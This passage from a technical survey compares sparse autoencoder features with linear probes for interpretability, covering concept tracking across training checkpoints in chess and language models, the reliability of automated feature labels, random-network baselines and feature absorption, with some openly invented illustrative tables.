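| Autoencoder | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
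| Trained further on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction kept enough information to classify familiar prompts almost perfectly, but it lost some of the information that made the probe reliable on unfamiliar ones. A test on familiar prompts alone would have missed nearly all of this loss. Because this probe could use the whole reconstruction, the loss can't be due only to the concept being split among features.

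The linear probe was almost perfect, which left the autoencoder almost no room to do better and weakens the result as evidence against dictionaries. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even an ideal dictionary might not have a short list of features for it. They say they can't distinguish this possibility from a badly fitted dictionary.

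Other studies make it less likely that the choice of task explains the features' poor results. Smith and colleagues report that Kantamneni and colleagues compared the methods across a wide variety of datasets and found that sparse probes on autoencoder features rarely performed best. The features had an advantage when many labels were wrong, and possibly when there were few examples. They did better on simple datasets where one feature closely matched the concept. A group at Apollo Research also found that linear probes were better at detecting deceptive behaviour.

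Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, found a slight advantage for dictionary features in detecting misuse of biology. They took each feature's highest activation in the prompt, which helps if the evidence is scattered. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that this approach did not consistently beat probes that learn which tokens to attend to. Some of the advantage may therefore come from how a method combines information across tokens rather than from the dictionary.

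In response to these findings, Smith and colleagues gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept autoencoders as one tool among others. I think the evidence supports that decision for concepts that people can label. With a good set of examples, a linear probe takes less compute than an autoencoder and is usually at least as accurate.

### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

Defenders of dictionaries often argue that they are meant to reveal unexpected concepts, so tests with known labels measure the wrong thing. In an example from Smith and colleagues, one of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before running the main comparison.

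The linear probe in that comparison therefore benefited from what researchers had found using the autoencoder. Without those findings, it might have learned to detect question marks and done worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature predicted grammaticality about as accurately as the dataset's own labels, because many labels were wrong.

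Linear probes can also lead to such discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues found accidental differences by running one on ordinary text and reading the passages it scored highest. The probe is trained on labels, but these passages can reveal that it has learned something other than the labeled concept. Smith and colleagues think the same approach would have worked for them.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero's hidden states for chess concepts without using human labels, which no list of human concepts could have supplied. It used AlphaZero's training history to choose complex positions. To check that a concept carried real information, it tested whether another AI system could learn it. Four leading grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts.

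Even with this defence, a dictionary may not give a complete inventory of a network's concepts. OthelloGPT uses its internal board, yet the early autoencoders found few of the board states that probes could read. A dictionary that misses many of the concepts we can check probably also misses some that we can't. A feature for an unexpected concept is worth investigating, but the lack of one is poor evidence that the network has not learned the concept.

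### When the onset belongs to the dictionary

These comparisons matter for tracking because a label stays the same throughout training, while a dictionary may represent the same concept differently at each checkpoint. For example, "a knight stands on f3" is true of the same chess positions at step 1,000 and step 100,000, so a researcher who trains the same kind of probe at both steps measures agreement with the same labels.

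The next table gives invented F1 scores for this property in a chess model. The researcher has fitted a separate autoencoder at each step.

| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden states | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Best single feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| All high-precision features together | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

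With a threshold of 0.70, the probe first detects the concept between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The best single feature first detects it between steps 4,000 and 8,000, but no longer does by step 16,000. Combining features moves the onset to between steps 2,000 and 4,000 and removes the false disappearance. The model may have changed very little after step 4,000, with the autoencoders first splitting the concept among several features, then representing it with a single feature, then splitting it again.

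Smith and colleagues' reconstruction test could show which of these onsets to believe. At each checkpoint, the researcher would train one probe on the hidden states and another on the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. If both probes score well but no single feature does, the autoencoder has spread the concept over several features. If only the probe on the hidden states scores well, the autoencoder has lost information that the hidden states contain. If both score badly, the autoencoder isn't the cause, though the concept may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. Refitting the autoencoder at step 8,000 with several seeds would show whether the jump in the best feature's score there was due to chance in the fitting.

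A concept that never gets an entry in a crosscoder's shared dictionary has no norm curve, and one concept may occupy several entries, as repeated text did in Ge and colleagues' largest dictionary. Testing the entries against labels from outside the dictionary, such as the state of a game board, would reveal both problems.

Labels cause a different problem when the network develops a better concept than the one the labels describe. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's threat score at first became easier to predict from its hidden states, then harder. After about step 100,000, Stockfish's material score also became harder to predict from the later layers. AlphaZero may have used the information in earlier layers and then discarded it, encoded it in a way that linear probes miss, or come to value pieces and threats differently from Stockfish. These explanations are more plausible than AlphaZero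 forgetting about threats and material, because its play was improving.

The largest prediction errors suggest that Stockfish and AlphaZero evaluate some positions differently. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's predictions of Stockfish's overall evaluation were least accurate. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White too strongly, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search, so its evaluation function can ignore them, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently has to look ahead somewhat on its own. The probe's errors arose partly because the network's hidden state contained information that Stockfish's evaluation left out.

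Researchers can combine the methods to reduce both problems. For example, factorisation suggested that AlphaZero counts how many opposing pieces can move to each square. A short program can compute that count exactly for any position, so researchers can use it as a label for probes. Probing for the count at every checkpoint would then show when the network began to represent it, without the need to factorise each checkpoint and match the patterns. Researchers could also factorise a few earlier checkpoints and probe for any concepts those suggest, to avoid looking only for concepts that survived to the end of training.

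## How interpretable the discovered features are

Calling a direction in a network interpretable can mean different things for probes and dictionary features. The researcher chooses the attribute a probe is trained to detect, so the name of its direction is certain, but the direction may also pick up other properties that tend to accompany that attribute in the labelled examples. The decoder gives the exact direction of a dictionary feature, but researchers have to guess the feature's name from the texts that activate it.

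A probe can classify every example correctly even when its direction mixes two properties. Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state is 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones, and another is 1 for nouns that refer to people and 0 for other nouns. In the training examples, 80% of plural nouns refer to people, but only 20% of singular ones do. A simple probe for plurality uses the difference between the two classes' average hidden states as its direction, which is (1, 0.6) in this case. The readings along this direction are 1 for "tables", 1.6 for "teachers", 0.6 for "teacher" and 0 for "table", so a cut-off of 0.8 classifies all four correctly. But removing the direction from the hidden states would also lower the people coordinate of "teacher" from 1 to 0.74.

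### Writing and testing a label

Dictionaries have far too many features to label by hand, so researchers use language models to label them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of web text through the network and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed, and asked it to describe what the passages had in common. They then tested the description by having a language model use it to judge which other passages activated the feature.

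In this test, called detection, the model judges whole passages. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature. Both cost at least five times less than simulation, the older method that Cunningham and colleagues used, in which the model has to predict the activation on every token. One way to compute a detection score is

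score = ½ (share of activating passages accepted + share of other passages rejected)

so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a feature responds to words for going back or giving back, and its strongest activations are all on "returns" in texts about investments. The table gives invented results for two labels, tested on 100 activating passages (ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range) and 100 others.

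| Label | Accepted, 10 strongest | Accepted, all 100 activating | Wrongly accepted, 100 others | Score, strongest only | Score, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Profits on investments" | 10 | 44 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| "Going back or giving back" | 9 | 80 | 12 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

If the researcher tests only the strongest passages, the narrow label scores higher and the feature seems almost perfectly understood, but across the full range of activations that label misses more than half of the activating passages. Paulo and colleagues found the same pattern in real features. Labels written from the strongest examples were better at excluding inactive passages but missed more of the weakly active ones. Labels written from the whole range were sometimes too broad to be useful. This is a reason for caution about Ge and colleagues' complexity scores and Bayazit and colleagues' annotations, which both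 rely on the strongest activations.

Using equal numbers of active and inactive passages overstates a label's accuracy in another way. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of passages, or at most 100 in a million. At the rates in the table, the broader label would fit at most 80 of those 100 passages, along with about 120,000 in which the feature is inactive. Despite the label's score of 0.84, fewer than one in a thousand of the passages that fit it would activate the feature.

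A feature with a low score can still have a clear meaning. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that has a detection score of only 0.6 because the texts that activate it have no simple description. But activating it makes the model produce words about reputation, so its effect is easy to name. On average, features with low fuzzing scores were slightly easier to explain by their effects than features with high fuzzing scores.

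### Would the same feature get the same score twice?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much these scores depend on arbitrary choices. They scored features of Pythia 160M and Apertus-8B repeatedly, changing the text collection, the random sample of passages, the model that wrote the labels, or the wording of the labels. They measured consistency by

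ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

where the variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when the researcher changes the procedure. An ICC of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score, and they count anything below 0.5 as poor.

When they drew a new sample of passages for Pythia 160M, the ICC was 0.18 for detection, 0.35 for fuzzing and about zero for simulation. When they only reworded the labels, it was 0.82 for detection but 0.24 for fuzzing. They conclude that detection is the most stable score overall and that researchers should not rely on fuzzing alone. Paulo and colleagues, however, had found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across 81 features, compared with 0.59 for detection. A score can agree with human ratings on average and still misjudge individual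 features. The ICC can also be low because most features score about the same.

Average scores were steadier, with the mean detection score in Pythia 160M ranging only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections. But with detection or simulation, the ten highest-scoring features in one sample of passages overlapped with the ten highest in another no more than chance would predict. A curve of average scores over training may therefore be usable if the researcher keeps the procedure the same throughout. If one feature's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 between two checkpoints, however, the second sample may just have contained easier passages. Scoring each feature on several samples per checkpoint would show how much its score varies between samples.

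van der Ben and colleagues also found that these choices together accounted for more variation than the type of autoencoder did. Comparing interpretability scores from separate papers is therefore unlikely to show which autoencoder, or which stage of training, has the clearer features.

### Clear features in untrained networks

If high interpretability scores reflected what a network had learned, features from a network with random weights should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted autoencoders to the trained models, to the step-0 checkpoints, and to copies with the trained weights replaced by random numbers of similar size. As a further control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for each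 occurrence of a token, so repeated tokens had different vectors.

They labelled 100 features per autoencoder and scored them mainly by fuzzing. In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Detection gave similar results. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed in larger models. Because these comparisons use averages, the instability of individual scores matters less.

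The examples show a difference that the scores did not capture. In the step-0 network, one feature's label begins with "Nouns denoting people who train others". Its strongest activations are all on the word "trainers", in passages about sports coaches, medical simulators and shoes, so the feature detects the word regardless of its meaning. In the trained network, by contrast, a feature for economic growth and business is active on both "Development" and "Authority".

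Heap and colleagues measured this difference by how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ*ₖ* p*ₖ* log₂ p*ₖ*

Here p*ₖ* is token *k*'s share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature active only on "trainers" has H = 0, and one spread equally over four words has H = 2. H rose from the early layers to the later ones in trained networks but stayed low in the random networks. A large H alone doesn't show that a network has learned to group different words by meaning, because the control's features had the largest values and no clear meaning. Some features of the trained network combined a large H with a high interpretability score, which is better evidence of such grouping.

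Random layers can preserve clear features because multiplying a sum of features by a random matrix M gives

Mh = x₁(MW₁) + x₂(MW₂) + x₃(MW₃) + …

The multiplication changes the directions but not the strengths *xᵢ*. If a feature stood for the word "trainers" beforehand, an autoencoder may still be able to find a feature for that word afterwards. Operations such as ReLU complicate this, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that a random network with a ReLU kept the sparse structure of its input and may even have strengthened it. They do not determine whether keeping or strengthening that structure explains the results in Pythia.

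### Why random chess models gave a different result

Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess and language models give different results because of the data. Words are sparse and already carry meaning, while a useful chess concept such as a fork may not be sparse, and no single token in the list of moves represents it.

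The two studies also used different criteria to judge features. In the automated test, the label can be anything that the activating texts have in common, including a single word, while Karvonen and colleagues' board scores require the feature to match a fact about the position. To represent "there is a knight on f3" late in a game, a network has to compute whether the knight has moved or been captured since it arrived. A random network may preserve the information that "Nf3" appears in the text, but it has not learned that computation. Even in their trained models, Karvonen and colleagues found many features for surface properties such as particular tokens. Such features would probably be easy for a language model to label, so a random chess model might well do better on automated scores than on the board scores.

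This matters most for early checkpoints, where the network is still close to random. If a researcher finds hundreds of clearly labelled features at step 128, most of them may be word detectors that were there before training rather than concepts the network has learned. Ge and colleagues found many features in Pythia that were present from step 0, and Stecher and colleagues report that roughly a third of their persistent features were already weakly active at that step. Interpretability scores therefore need the step-0 network as a baseline, as probe accuracy does. Plotting H beside the interpretability score would also help show when features stop depending on single words.

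### Random baselines from 2026

As a control, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for readable features in untrained networks and found almost none. It searched the models' raw coordinates instead of fitting autoencoders. In untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of 175 candidates reached the required score of 0.75, and a search without labels found nothing. In untrained Mistral 7B, 11 candidates passed, and the search without labels found one feature, which responded to unrelated tokens such as "widely", "installed" and "EqualTo".

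This is compatible with Heap and colleagues' result, because an autoencoder can find information along any direction, including those that a search of single coordinates would miss. The paper also required its features to be coherent and specific, which is stricter than testing whether some description predicts the activations.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fitted autoencoders to a trained model, Gemma 2 2B, but restricted what the autoencoders could learn. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The features from this version had an average detection score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for those from a normal autoencoder.

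That restriction still allows a lot of learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can also have a cosine of 0.6 to any useful direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far above chance. The encoder was also free to learn when each feature should be active.

Freezing the encoder is a harder test because each feature keeps a random direction and the autoencoder learns only the threshold and the decoder. About 30% of features still scored above 0.7. Some features will therefore look interpretable by luck, but the scores can still be used to distinguish a badly restricted autoencoder from a normal one. A random autoencoder tests whether fitting the dictionary produced the features, whereas a random network tests whether training the network did.

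Korznikov and colleagues also fitted autoencoders to artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, and nearly all of those were common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. Autoencoders fitted to early checkpoints could likewise reconstruct activations well while missing most rare features.

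A feature that is easy to label may not appear again when the autoencoder is retrained with a different seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that rarely recur across seeds mostly respond to uncommon surface patterns, judging by both their activations and their automatic labels.

### A missing letter

Even a correct label can stop fitting when a different dictionary divides the concept differently. For example, if a network has a direction for words that start with S, a small dictionary might represent it with one feature, and a larger one might split that feature into capital and lower-case S. Both new labels would be accurate, even if one-to-one matching recorded the split as features appearing and disappearing.

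*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a more misleading fault, in which a general feature stays inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature represents the same information there. Suppose the word "short" has its own direction, perpendicular to the one for "starts with S", and both are active at strength 1 whenever the word occurs. If the entry for "short" points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the hidden state alone, with a lower L1 penalty than two separate entries would have, as with the rows of discs in Othello. Training therefore favors switching off the "starts with S" feature on "short" while leaving it active on "snake". In a TopK autoencoder, the same change frees one of the K places.

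If this happens to a few common words that make up 40% of the S-words in a text, the letter feature fires on only the other 60%, and its F1 score falls from 1 to 0.75. A probe for the first letter could remain perfect, because the hidden states haven't changed. Someone who looked only at the feature's F1 curve might wrongly conclude that the network was losing information about first letters.

Absorption can also make a feature seem to emerge later than it did. Hidden states identify individual words even before training, so common words may have dictionary entries from the start. When the network later learns first letters, those entries can absorb the new information, and a general letter feature may appear only once the network has learned the letters of rarer words. To check for this, researchers can fit a probe for the letter and compare its direction with the decoder directions of the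 word entries. In the example, the entry for "short" has a cosine of 0.71 with the letter direction, whereas an entry that represented only the word would have a cosine of zero.

Stecher and colleagues checked their persistent features for signs of absorption by comparing the eight most activating tokens of each linked pair. In 99.6% of 916 links, the two features shared fewer than half of these tokens. They conclude that the links reflect features that occur in related contexts, not general categories that contain specific ones. But absorption makes a general feature inactive on the tokens where the specific feature is active, which lowers the overlap and may prevent a link from forming. The check is therefore poor evidence that the dictionaries were free of absorption.

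### Testing the final label at earlier checkpoints

Researchers often label a feature once and use that label for every checkpoint. To test whether the label fits throughout training, they could compute a detection score for the end-of-training label at each earlier checkpoint. The activating passages would have to be ones that activate the feature at that checkpoint. For comparison, a language model would write a new label from those passages, and the researchers would score both labels on passages the model had not seen.

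The table gives invented scores for a feature that narrows during training, like Xu and colleagues' feature for "firm".

| Label tested | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final label, "companies" | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| New label written at that checkpoint | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Label taken from an unrelated feature | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

At step 1,000, suppose 40 of the 100 activating passages are about companies. The scorer accepts 38 of these and 2 of the 100 inactive passages, which gives an accuracy of 0.68. The new label's much higher score shows that the feature already had a clear but different meaning. If both labels had scored near 0.5, the feature would have had no meaning that the language model could describe. If the final label had scored 0.94 throughout, one label would have been enough to describe the feature at every step.

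The test doesn't work with a basic crosscoder, because its activations are the same at every checkpoint, so the final label would get the same score each time. The test needs activations computed from one checkpoint's hidden states, as in Xu and colleagues' series of autoencoders or in separate dictionaries with matched features.

Stecher and colleagues' separate dictionaries would be suitable, but they labelled their 51 persistent features in Pythia 160M from the final checkpoint. Most of these features' activations already resembled the final ones at step 1,000, which suggests that many of the labels would also be accurate at that step, at least for features selected for stable activations. Xu and colleagues' example shows that other labels would be inaccurate, but neither result is a substitute for scoring the labels themselves.

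Stecher and colleagues tested whether a second language model would interpret the features the same way. Without seeing the original labels, it proposed the same concept for 18 of 20 features. The two models agreed less often on how clear a feature was, giving the same confidence rating for only 10. For one feature whose top eight tokens were all symbols for unreadable characters, one model labeled it noise with low confidence, while the other confidently labeled it a detector of encoding errors. For each feature, both models saw the same eight tokens and the same effects on the output, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels predict activations on other text or at other checkpoints.

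### Concepts that have no name

All these tests assume that a suitable description of each feature exists. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in AlphaZero's later layers. AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so it may well use concepts that chess players have never named.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues tested whether their four grandmasters could learn such concepts from examples. The players first chose moves in positions that illustrated a concept, then studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and finally tried new positions. They matched AlphaZero's choices more often after studying them. This suggests that people can learn something from a direction in a network without first having a word for it. With only four players, though, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the concepts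 and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for concepts that networks have and people lack, and for human concepts that people want to teach to networks. A useful word would have to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey something precise. To demonstrate this, they trained new words that changed the length of a language model's answers or made them more varied. People already have words for length and variety, so the demonstration shows that a new word can control a model, but not that it can help people understand an unfamiliar concept.

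The grandmaster study comes closer to testing understanding, and researchers could adapt it to features that automated labelling can't describe. They could show people examples that do and don't activate a feature, then ask them to sort new ones. If people learned to sort these accurately, researchers could repeat the test with activations from earlier checkpoints and follow the concept through training without first agreeing on a name for it.
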